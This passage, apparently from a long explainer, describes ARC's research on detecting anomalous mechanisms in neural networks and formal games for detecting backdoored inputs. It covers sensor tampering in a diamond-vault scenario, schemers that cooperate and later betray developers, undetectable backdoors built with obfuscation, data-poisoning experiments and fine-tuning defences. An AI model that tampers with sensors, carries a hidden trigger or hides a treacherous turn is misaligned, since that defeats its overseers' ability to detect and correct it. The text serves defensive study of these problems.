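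The positions have since moved closer on the need for tests, but not on which tests to use. ARC responded to the debate in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as test cases for efforts to understand networks completely, and says they are challenging despite their size. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while forcing the assistant to pass all the information it uses through a short list of human-readable concepts. The assistant's performance on this task serves as the measurement, and it can improve with more data. Two of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested in August 2026 were also AI systems trained to interpret activations, though they did not use this design, and neither helped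 predict a model's behaviour.

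## Attempts to define "for a different reason"

A benchmark for MAD needs labels for which cases are anomalous. Its builders usually label each case by how they made it, for example by whether the input contains a backdoor trigger. But the labels are supposed to record which mechanism produced each output, and nobody can check that they do without a definition of "mechanism". If a detector misses a tenth of the labeled anomalies, it may be a poor detector, or the network may have processed those inputs in the ordinary way. Even a detector that catches them all may have picked up something other than the mechanism that those inputs have in common.

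A physics example that Filan put to Xu in 2023 shows how much depends on the definition. A small ball starts from rest at height h and slides down a frictionless ramp. It reaches the bottom at speed √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, whatever the ramp's shape. Suppose every trusted case has a straight ramp and the new one has a loop in the middle. If conservation of energy explains the ball's speed, the loop changes nothing. If the explanation is based on the forces on a ball sliding down a straight slope, it doesn't apply to the loop. A detector that doesn't flag the loop is right under the first explanation and wrong under the second, so its score depends on which one the benchmark's builders had in mind.

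### Explanations weaker than proofs

ARC tries to define mechanisms using explanations. Mathematical proofs are the obvious kind of explanation, but they are usually infeasible for large computations. Xu pointed out that if a computer simulates every particle of the ball and the ramp, about the only way to prove the final speed is to run the simulation. The energy argument is still a good reason to expect a certain speed, and anyone who notices a strong wind can adjust the argument to account for it.

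ARC calls arguments of this kind heuristic explanations and wants a formal language for them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu made a first attempt in November 2022, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation. The first guess at the average of A × B is the average of A times the average of B. If an argument then points out that A and B are correlated, the estimate gains a term for their covariance:

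E[AB] = E[A] · E[B] + Cov(A, B)

For a neural network, an estimator would propagate averages like these from layer to layer. The explanation would be the correlations the estimator has to track for its final estimate to be accurate.

Arguments that are open to revision can mislead in a way that proofs can't. For example, if the terms of a long sum are +1 or −1, apparently at random, zero is a sensible first estimate, but someone who reveals only the positive terms can keep pushing it up. Xu's remedy is to show the estimator every term that person looked at, including the ones they left out. If +1 and −1 were equally likely beforehand, looking at more terms won't bias the estimate on average. He described this as what ARC intuitively wanted, and there may be other solutions.

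### The sub-explanation test

Suppose that such explanations exist and that somebody can find them. There is still the problem that the trusted set may not be perfectly clean, so a full explanation of it may include a little tampering. Nobody knows which parts of the explanation are the bad ones, only that they are rare. ARC proposed the following test:

1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted set, for instance why the diamond so often appears on camera.
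2. Choose a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour that could be due to tampering or other bad reasons.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the mechanisms in the full explanation, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. On a new input, work out how much of the behaviour each of these sub-explanations accounts for, and take the lowest figure. If even one of them fails to account for it, raise the alarm.

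The complete set of good reasons is one of the sub-explanations that qualify in step 3, though nobody can tell which one. If every qualifying sub-explanation covers the new input, then the set of good reasons covers it too.

Suppose the diamond appears on camera for one of three reasons. In 60% of these cases nobody tries to steal it, in 39% a guard stops a thief, and in 1% someone has tampered with the camera. If ε is 0.02, a sub-explanation has to cover at least 98% of the cases.

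| Reasons kept | Share covered | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, guard, tampering | 1.00 | yes |
| No attempt, guard | 0.99 | yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.61 | no |
| Guard, tampering | 0.40 | no |

The detector flags a new input that involves tampering, because the sub-explanation in the second row doesn't account for it. An input in which a guard stops a thief passes, because both qualifying sub-explanations account for the picture.

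The guard's work can also be described more finely, perhaps as 39 ways to stop a thief, each responsible for 1% of the cases. A sub-explanation can then omit any one of them and still cover 0.99, so the detector raises the alarm whichever way the guard stops the thief. On inputs like the trusted ones, it flags 40% of cases, and 39 out of every 40 alarms are false. No other value of ε helps, because tampering has the same weight as each of the 39 harmless reasons.

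When the reasons are separate like these, the test flags any reason whose share is no greater than ε. ARC considers the resulting false alarms mild and manageable. One remedy is a cleaner trusted set. If tampering made up only 0.01% of the cases, ε could be 0.001, and all 39 ways of stopping a thief would pass. Another remedy is to have the AI propose plans that succeed for each reason about as often as plans in the trusted data do.

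A definition of "mechanism" was supposed to determine whether the guard's work is one reason or 39, and neither remedy does. Xu doubted that real programs divide into mechanisms that can be counted. He expected "an entire layered mess of different mechanisms constantly interacting". ARC also warns that the test must only allow selections that resemble picking terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could leave out individual cases at will, one of them would always omit exactly the input under examination, and the detector would flag every input.

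### Two sensors and a shared cause

A clever defence that never occurs in the trusted set accounts for none of the behaviour there, so the test above would flag it along with the tampering. ARC tries to separate the two with a second sensor, a scale under the diamond.

The camera and the scale are on together in 50% of the trusted cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because a real diamond sets off both. The behaviour to explain is now the joint reading, "both sensors are on". Any sub-explanation that covers, say, 99.9% of it on the trusted set must include the link from the diamond to the joint reading.

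On a new input, a sub-explanation must also account for each sensor separately. The detector raises the alarm if it finds a sub-explanation that accounts for the camera and for the scale but not for their joint reading.

Suppose the AI protects the diamond by building a wall, which it never did in the trusted cases. A sub-explanation that accounts for the camera has to include the fact that the wall stopped the thief and the diamond is still there. The sub-explanation already contains the link from the diamond to the joint reading, so the joint reading follows and the input passes.

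If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, a sub-explanation can include tampering with the camera, tampering with the scale, and the assumption that faults in the two never coincide. This assumption barely weakens the explanation of the trusted set, where simultaneous faults were very rare. But it leaves the joint reading on the new input unexplained, so the detector raises the alarm.

ARC needs an estimator that can miss an obvious consequence unless the explanation points it out. For example, it could treat "the camera is on" and "the scale is on" as true without treating "both are on" as true. This sounds absurd, and no probability distribution over possible situations would allow it, which is one of the reasons Xu gave for not using ordinary distributions as explanations.

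Xu also described a version with five levers, each costing a dollar to pull. The first three together build the wall, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. A search for the cheapest way to get both readings will choose the last two levers. The test should reject that plan and accept building the wall, even if the AI has never done either before.

Filan objected that a capable AI is itself a shared cause. If it wants both sensors on and reliably gets what it wants, that explains why both read on. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the particular action works, which in this case means interfering with one sensor and then the other. He admitted he found this part confusing. His reply works only if the definition excludes explanations as general as "the AI wanted it", which is the same difficulty as with the ball on the ramp.

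### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a rival notion of explanation called causal scrubbing. A researcher proposes which parts of a network matter and how they influence one another. To test the proposal, she replaces an input with another that should lead to the same result if the proposal is right, and runs the network on it. If the network still performs about as well, the proposal has captured what matters. ARC thought in 2022 that causal scrubbing could play the same role in its plan and would probably run into similar difficulties. Xu's main reservation about such methods was that they often involve measuring some things empirically, whereas ARC wanted explanations derived entirely from the computation.

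A scrubbed network can also perform well when the proposal is wrong. *MAD Agenda* repeats one of Redwood's own examples, a game in which a model must say whether a logical formula has a solution, as half of them do. In hard mode, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and abstaining scores 0. The model can only guess, so it sensibly abstains in hard mode and guesses in easy mode.

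Someone now falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. To test this on a hard formula, the procedure looks for replacement inputs that should produce the same answer. Half the time it picks another hard formula, and the model abstains. The other half it picks an easy formula on which the model happened to guess the correct answer for the original, which earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages 5 points in hard mode, where the real model scores 0, because the procedure's choice of replacements introduces the right answers.

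Errors in an explanation can also cancel. If one part of a network pushes an output up and another holds it down, an explanation that ignores both may look accurate. In MAD, this false explanation could then be included in the list of acceptable sub-explanations and raise alarms, or fail to raise them, for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Even with a perfect definition, a detector might need too much computation to be practical. Christiano discussed this possibility in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using a test for prime numbers that goes back to Fermat. A number n passes the test if, for a random number a below n, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes always pass and most other numbers fail within a few tries, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 ×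 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560.

So a number can pass Fermat's test for two different reasons, and the result doesn't show which. One better test keeps halving the exponent. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only have been 1 or 560, so 561 is not prime.

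Mathematicians had Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests without this flaw. Christiano saw no obvious way to get from Fermat's test to the later ones automatically. Similarly, an AI might learn to predict what the sensors will show even though no one, including the AI, has an efficient way to tell real safety from tampering. Understanding the network wouldn't help in that case, because it would contain no such test.

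Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently. He didn't find this very reassuring, because it is hard to search for counterexamples to a claim that nobody has stated precisely. He thought there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The theorems on detecting backdoors avoid part of this difficulty by stipulating what counts as an anomaly.

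### Matolcsi's objections

In 2025 ARC pointed readers to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked there on theory until that January. He doubted that anyone could distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots after the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. Matolcsi doubted that any definition would treat this as the usual reason for the diamond to be there while treating tampering as unusual. He expected false alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill. His former colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen, but thought only stranger events would cause them. He added that the disagreement might not be meaningful, because there was no actual algorithm to disagree about.

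By then, ARC's answer was that half-finished tampering can leave the sensors inconsistent. If we delete half of the actions of an AI that honestly guards the diamond, the thief may succeed, but the camera and the scale will both show that the diamond is gone. If we delete half of the actions of an AI that tampers with both sensors, the sensors may contradict each other. Matolcsi thought this was clever but could see no clear connection to heuristic explanations. The approach also fails if the thief tampers too. An honest AI would then have to defend both sensors, and deleting half of its actions would leave one of them compromised, so the detector would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

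Matolcsi also shared the worry that a schemer cooperates and later betrays its developers for the same reason. ARC had tried to address this in 2022 by looking at what makes the outputs vary. While the schemer is cooperating, its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, and its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns on its developers, its answers vary with its strategy. Matolcsi accepted that such a distinction might exist but never understood why ARC was confident that it did. A schemer might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage throughout training, in which case a later betrayal would have precedents in the trusted data.

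ARC often worked on an easier problem, called safe distillation, to avoid arguments about what counts as an anomaly. It involves a slow model that everyone trusts and a fast model that was trained to do the same tasks but may be a schemer. An anomaly is a case where the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't. The detector has to detect these cases without taking longer than the fast model, so it can't just run the slow one and compare. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC would have to solve this problem on the way to solving MAD.

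Matolcsi thought the clearer definition helped very little. Suppose the slow model plays chess by exhaustively searching all possible continuations, and the fast one is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search. If the slow model also searches the web or consults people, any explanation of why the two agree has to include facts about the web and about people.

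Matolcsi worried most that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the training texts did, and an explanation has to take this as given. But it shouldn't also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, because a scheming model could then go undetected. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had a much clearer answer than before. Under this answer, an explanation should assume the simplest facts about the data that suffice and derive everything else from the computation. This gives a principled reason to assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is simple, but not that the model behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC has not yet tested the approach on networks trained on real data. One of Matolcsi's former colleagues replied that false alarms in MAD were among the objections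 that worried them most.

### From anomaly detection to estimation

In his 2023 conversation with Filan, Xu gave ARC's plans a one in seven chance of working out roughly as intended within about five years. He had been saying five years for a while, so he shortened it to about four and a half, or around the beginning of 2028. He thought the most likely outcome was that ARC would get nothing, but if it got anything, he expected it to solve both the familiar and the unfamiliar cases.

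ARC's priorities have changed since then. In 2022 it spent about a third of its research on formalising explanations and another third on using them for MAD. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which one ARC researcher speaks for himself, describes the current plan. ARC would watch a network as it trains, record each new piece of structure, and use the record to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. MAD is the only one of the plan's five ingredients marked optional. The researcher writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly deprioritised the work.

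Most of the effort now goes into estimating what a network does without extrapolating from samples of its behaviour. He illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from zero and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It doesn't assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Avoiding that assumption would matter for a schemer that behaved well in every test, because it might behave differently elsewhere.

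Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the tiny AlgZoo networks.

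The 10% refers to the goals of finding explanations automatically, extending them to models trained on real data, and using them to make accurate estimates. It isn't a forecast for MAD or directly comparable with Xu's one in seven. Christiano still believes that explanations will help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, but he leaves this to a footnote and says ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently.

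In the discussion that followed, Christiano explained how estimation might partly serve the same purpose. ARC expects that a good explanation of a chess program would make it possible to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program stopped trying, its predicted chance of winning would fall, even though the explanation didn't include the concept of "trying". Similarly, an estimate of the chance that investigators would find something horribly wrong should jump when an AI starts a takeover. But it wouldn't jump if the AI could ensure that investigators found nothing. He acknowledged that, to handle that case, ARC still needs a way to refer to the causes of its observations, not just the observations.

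## What can be proved about detecting backdoored inputs

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues got around the lack of a definition of "mechanism" by studying a narrower problem, in which an anomaly is an input on which someone has deliberately changed a function's output. They modeled this as a game between an attacker and a defender and worked out when the defender can win.

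As in MAD, the defender judges a particular input. Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all can be much harder. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used cryptography to plant a backdoor in one kind of model so that no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a normally trained one, even with full access to the weights.

### The game

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. Both players know the class F that the functions come from, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size.

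1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or f\* with the trigger.
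5. The defender says which of the two it is.

The defender can read the full description of the function and draw more inputs from D, labelled by that function, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time, and a class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender would have no hope if the attacker could choose the trigger, because the attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they disagree, and call either one the original. Even with a random trigger, it matters that the attacker has to commit to f before the trigger is drawn. Suppose n is 10, so that there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker commits to an f, and the trigger x\* is then drawn at random. Unless x\* is the input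 on which f outputs 1, f\* has to output 1 on x\* and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function outputs 1, and wins 1,023 times out of 1,024.

If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, they would pick the f that outputs 1 on x\*, and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. However the coin landed, the defender would see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

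### Learning a copy and comparing

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 1 on some interval of numbers and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both 2 and 5, only one of them, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. But given any three numbers, no interval contains the smallest and the largest without also containing the middle one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

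Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class with VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence falls short of certainty by dε, up to a constant factor. Their proof gives a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attack that limits every strategy's chance of winning to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is higher. For d = 1,000, the bounds are as follows.

| Largest share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Win rate the defender can guarantee | Win rate no defender can guarantee to exceed |
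|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50.05% |

In the last row, the attacker picks about a thousand inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and labels them at random. Changing only the trigger's label stays within the limit. The original and backdoored functions are then both random labellings, so the defender has no way to tell them apart.

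When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can win by learning a copy of the function:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Train a new function on these examples, and use it to predict the output on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with new samples, and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's actual output.

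A MAD detector starts from a trusted set, but here the labels come from a function that may have a backdoor. The defender relies on the changed inputs being rare. A sample of this size contains one of them at most a fifth of the time. Otherwise its labels match the original function's, so a copy trained on it usually predicts what the original would have output on the trigger, which is the opposite of what the backdoored function outputs. Larger samples would make each copy more accurate but would also be more likely to include changed inputs, so the defender trains many copies on small samples.

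In the first row of the table, each copy learns from 200,000 examples, and a classical learning method guarantees that it errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs. A false alarm requires at least half the votes to be wrong, which can happen on at most 1% of inputs. The bound on missed triggers is higher because contaminated samples may already have spoiled up to a quarter of the votes. With enough votes, the chance that they spoil more than that is negligible. Prediction errors then need to spoil only another quarter, which can happen on at most 2% of triggers. The two bounds average 1.5%, which gives the win rate of 98.5%.

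This defence uses only the labels the function gives to examples, not its internals. Fine-tuning a suspect model on trusted data is a similar, practical method. The defence catches backdoors because they change the output, so it would miss the tampering in the vault, where an accurate copy of the model would also predict a diamond on camera. Likewise, a perfect copy of Neyman's circuit would accept (70, 30, 70). In both cases the copy agrees with the original, so the defender raises no alarm.

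Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy that requires no retraining. The defender draws a random function from the class and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input. A function's probability of being drawn falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the suspect one. The guarantee is nearly as good. For a real network, the defender might approximate the draw by randomly varying the parameters, which should take less compute than training many copies. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for catching real backdoors.

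### Defenders with limited computing power

The learning method behind these bounds takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a strategy that runs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if such a strategy can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below the inverse of some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

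A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a fast algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, very probably finds a close approximation to it. The defender can use this algorithm to train the copies, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability, at least for artificial classes. A fast algorithm can't learn a class of 2ⁿ random functions, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't switch to a nearly identical function and the defender can accept every input. In a less trivial version, each function also has one exceptional input, and its description states that input and the output there. Learning is still infeasible, but the defender only has to check the description to see whether the input is the exception.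 Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

The attacker wins when the functions can be any Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express more or less anything a neural network can. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates the program that computes it. Obfuscating programs here means rewriting them so that no fast algorithm can distinguish two that behave identically. Once the attacker sees the trigger, they make a "punctured" key, which computes the function on every input except the trigger and gives no clue about its value there. They then write a backdoored program that uses the punctured key and has the wrong output for the trigger written in, and obfuscate this program too.

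A fast defender can do only negligibly better than guessing when trying to tell the original program from the backdoored one. The proof compares both with a third program, which uses the punctured key but has the correct output written in. This program behaves exactly like the original, so nobody can quickly distinguish the two after obfuscation. It differs from the backdoored program in a single bit, and someone who has only the punctured key can't tell whether that bit is correct.

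The proof assumes that one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions. The obstacle is purely computational. Since the two programs differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ, a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win. A fast defender who had the original key would also almost certainly win.

Real developers may have something like that key, because they can watch a model being trained. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests using information from training to get around obfuscation. In 2026 an ARC researcher said that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them, and gave this as a reason for the current plan to record structure as training adds it.

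Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the attacker's program. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data. It proves that if the rule that defines the triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, then the training procedure is itself an algorithm for learning that rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same procedure.

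Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. A harder rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. Under that rule, both sets of models performed at chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

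The result doesn't carry over directly to MAD. Kaneko's defender learns the backdoor from labelled triggers, which a MAD detector doesn't have, whereas the defender in ARC's game succeeds by learning the function without the backdoor. Kaneko also tried to find examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. If a trigger was any text containing one or two secret strings, the defender needed no extra examples. When a trigger had to contain ten, most runs missed the target of 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly.

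### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a backdoor in a tree by counting how many bits the tree checks for the given input. This requires no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once.

If the trees have at most 100 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of the time, the defender can flag any input whose path has 14 or more different questions. A leaf at the end of k different questions receives 1/2ᵏ of all inputs, so each leaf at the end of such a path receives fewer than one input in 10,000. There are at most 100 of these leaves, so the defender raises false alarms on less than 1% of inputs.

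The trigger is random too, so its path in the original tree almost always has at most 13 questions. It also has a path in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every question in both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. If the trees may disagree on fewer than one input in 100 million, the two paths must have at least 27 questions between them. At least 14 of those are in the backdoored tree, so the defender flags the trigger.

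Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it exploits the way the function computes its output, as this one does. It is much closer to the original idea of MAD than learning a copy, though what it detects is a rarely used path, whether or not anyone planted it. It also depends on the tree making rare paths easy to see. For Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR gates, a natural analogue would be to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four bits, the original formula is "x₄ AND x₃", and the backdoored one is

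((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. Read's construction works for any number of bits, and every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one does not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored formula is equivalent to "(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃)", where the first bracket is the backdoor. In the 21-bit version, that bracket is true for only about one input in a million. A defender who rewrote the formula this way could spot the backdoor, but a general defence would need a method for finding the right rewriting.

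### Triggers that are not random

ARC studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment. The original function represents a cooperative model, the backdoored function a schemer, and the trigger a sign that the schemer can safely defect. At first the theorem on VC dimension looks encouraging. A schemer that misbehaved on much more than a 1/d share of its training inputs would do so often enough for developers to train the behaviour away. So ε should be small, which is when the defender wins.

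But a schemer chooses when to defect, and may choose situations unlike any in training. A copy that is right on 99.5% of random inputs may still be wrong in those situations. There is also no cooperative original to recover. If ordinary training produced a schemer, training a copy in a similar way may produce another, and both may defect on the same inputs. ARC concedes that learning a copy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

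One way to avoid assuming that the trigger is random is to assume something about the correct answers instead. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without detecting them, using only a model's outputs. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which is easiest to see when the correct function f is exactly linear. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second from the first. Each query is random on its own, so a rare backdoor is unlikely to affect either, even if the attacker chose x. The paper's efficient defences cover functions close to linear or polynomial ones, among others, but nobody has a comparable description of what a cooperative AI system should do.

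ARC has suggested other versions of the game, such as ones where the attacker has limited computing power or the defender can see how the attacker computed the backdoored function. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. A detector that could spot the computation a model uses to identify that it is no longer in training should still work when the trigger isn't random. They acknowledged in 2024 that they had few examples of such defences.

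## How fine-tuning and regularisation can pass the test without telling mechanisms apart

In ARC's backdoor game, a defender can win by training a copy of the suspect function and checking whether the two agree. There is a cheap practical version of this, which needs only a trusted set and the ability to train the network:

1. Start with the suspect network f, and make a second network f′ using only trusted data.
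2. Run both networks on each untrusted input x.
3. Flag x if f(x) and f′(x) differ by more than some threshold.

There are several ways to make f′. Fine-tuning continues the training of f on trusted examples, often with weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Pruning deletes neurons that trusted inputs rarely activate. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the outputs of f on trusted inputs. Many defenders simply replace f with f′, which repairs the model without detecting anything. Detection has much the same requirement as repair, which is that the planted behaviour changes while ordinary behaviour stays as it was.

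Fine-tuning and regularisation can pass the test without telling mechanisms apart if the planted mechanism is inactive on trusted data. The network's accuracy on those data doesn't depend on the mechanism, so further training can gradually remove it, or a new network can fail to learn it, without any loss of accuracy there. This can happen even if nobody knows the mechanism exists.

### A model with two weights

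Suppose a model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x₁. The other input, x₂, is a trigger that is 0 in all the trusted data. An attacker has set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5. The model is exactly right on trusted inputs, but on the triggered input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, it outputs −1 + 5 = 4 instead of −1.

The defender fine-tunes the model on trusted data with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. If the loss is half the squared error, each step changes the weights like this:

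w₁ ← w₁ − 0.1 × [(w₁ − 1) + 0.01w₁]

w₂ ← w₂ − 0.1 × 0.01w₂ = 0.999w₂

When decay lowers w₁, the error on trusted data grows and training pushes w₁ back up, so it settles at 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Because x₂ is always 0 on trusted data, w₂ doesn't affect the error, and only decay changes it. It loses a thousandth of its value at every step, so after 3,000 steps it has fallen from 5 to 5 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25.

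The output on the triggered input is now −0.99 + 0.25 = −0.74, a change of 4.74, while the outputs on trusted inputs have changed by 0.01. Any threshold between those two numbers gives a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1.

The result depends on weight decay and on how long fine-tuning runs. Without decay, the error on trusted data is zero from the start, so neither weight changes. The weight w₂ stays at 5 and the detector flags nothing. With decay, the output on the triggered input stays positive until w₂ falls below w₁, which takes about 1,620 steps, so a defender who compared only the signs of the outputs after 1,000 steps would have missed the trigger.

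### The same function with one weight

The model f = w(x₁ + 5x₂), with w = 1, gives the same output as the original two-weight model on every input. But the normal answer and the trigger's effect now depend on the same weight, and fitting the trusted data keeps that weight close to 1. After the same 3,000 steps, w is 0.99 and the output on the triggered input has fallen from 4 to 3.96.

Other versions of the method fail in the same way. The pruned models in the table lose any weight that contributes nothing on trusted data. The new model starts with all its weights at zero and learns to imitate the old one without weight decay.

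| How the defender makes the second model | Output on the triggered input, separate weights | Output on the triggered input, shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning without decay | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning with decay | −0.74 | 3.96 |
| Pruning idle weights | −1 | 4 |
| Distillation into a new model | −1 | 4 |

In the shared model, all the outputs shrank by the same 1%, so the triggered one moved by 0.04 rather than 0.01 only because it was larger. A very low threshold, between those two values, would separate the triggered input from the trusted ones, but it would also flag a normal input with x₁ = 4, whose output would move by the same amount.

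The recipe can also flag harmless behaviour. Suppose x₂ marks an unusual kind of case instead of a trigger, and the right answer in such cases really is 5 higher. Suppose also that the two-weight model learned this from data the defender no longer has, and that the trusted set contains no such cases. The arithmetic is the same as before, so after 3,000 steps the skill has decayed, the two models disagree by 4.74, and the detector flags a correct answer.

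On a strict reading of MAD, this alarm is legitimate because the model did not use the skill on trusted inputs. But the size of the alarm does not indicate that the case is harmless.

Language models lose skills like this in practice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that after three safety-trained models were fine-tuned for one pass on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, their scores for harmful answers to dangerous requests rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defender who used Dolly as the trusted set would find that the original model refuses some dangerous requests that the fine-tuned model answers, and the detector would flag those refusals.

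Training for honesty can have a similar side effect. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) warns that this training can leave an assistant unable to keep a surprise or stay in character.

### Models that behaved well throughout training

A backdoored model has learned something it would not have learned from trusted data alone. In the two-weight model, the attacker left w₂ at 5. Training on trusted data moves w₂ towards 0, and the detector picks up that movement.

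Jenner and colleagues say, however, that fine-tuning on trusted data wouldn't make sense for a model that may be planning a treacherous turn, since the "trusted" data are just the normal training data. The model has already behaved well on all of these data, so there is no reason to expect more training on them to change it.

In the shared-weight model, the signal can disappear completely. Suppose nobody tampered with the model, and it reached its present state through ordinary training with the same decay. Its weight has already settled at 1/1.01 and stays there after another 3,000 steps. The output on the triggered input is 3.96 before and after those steps, so even the gap of 0.04 is gone.

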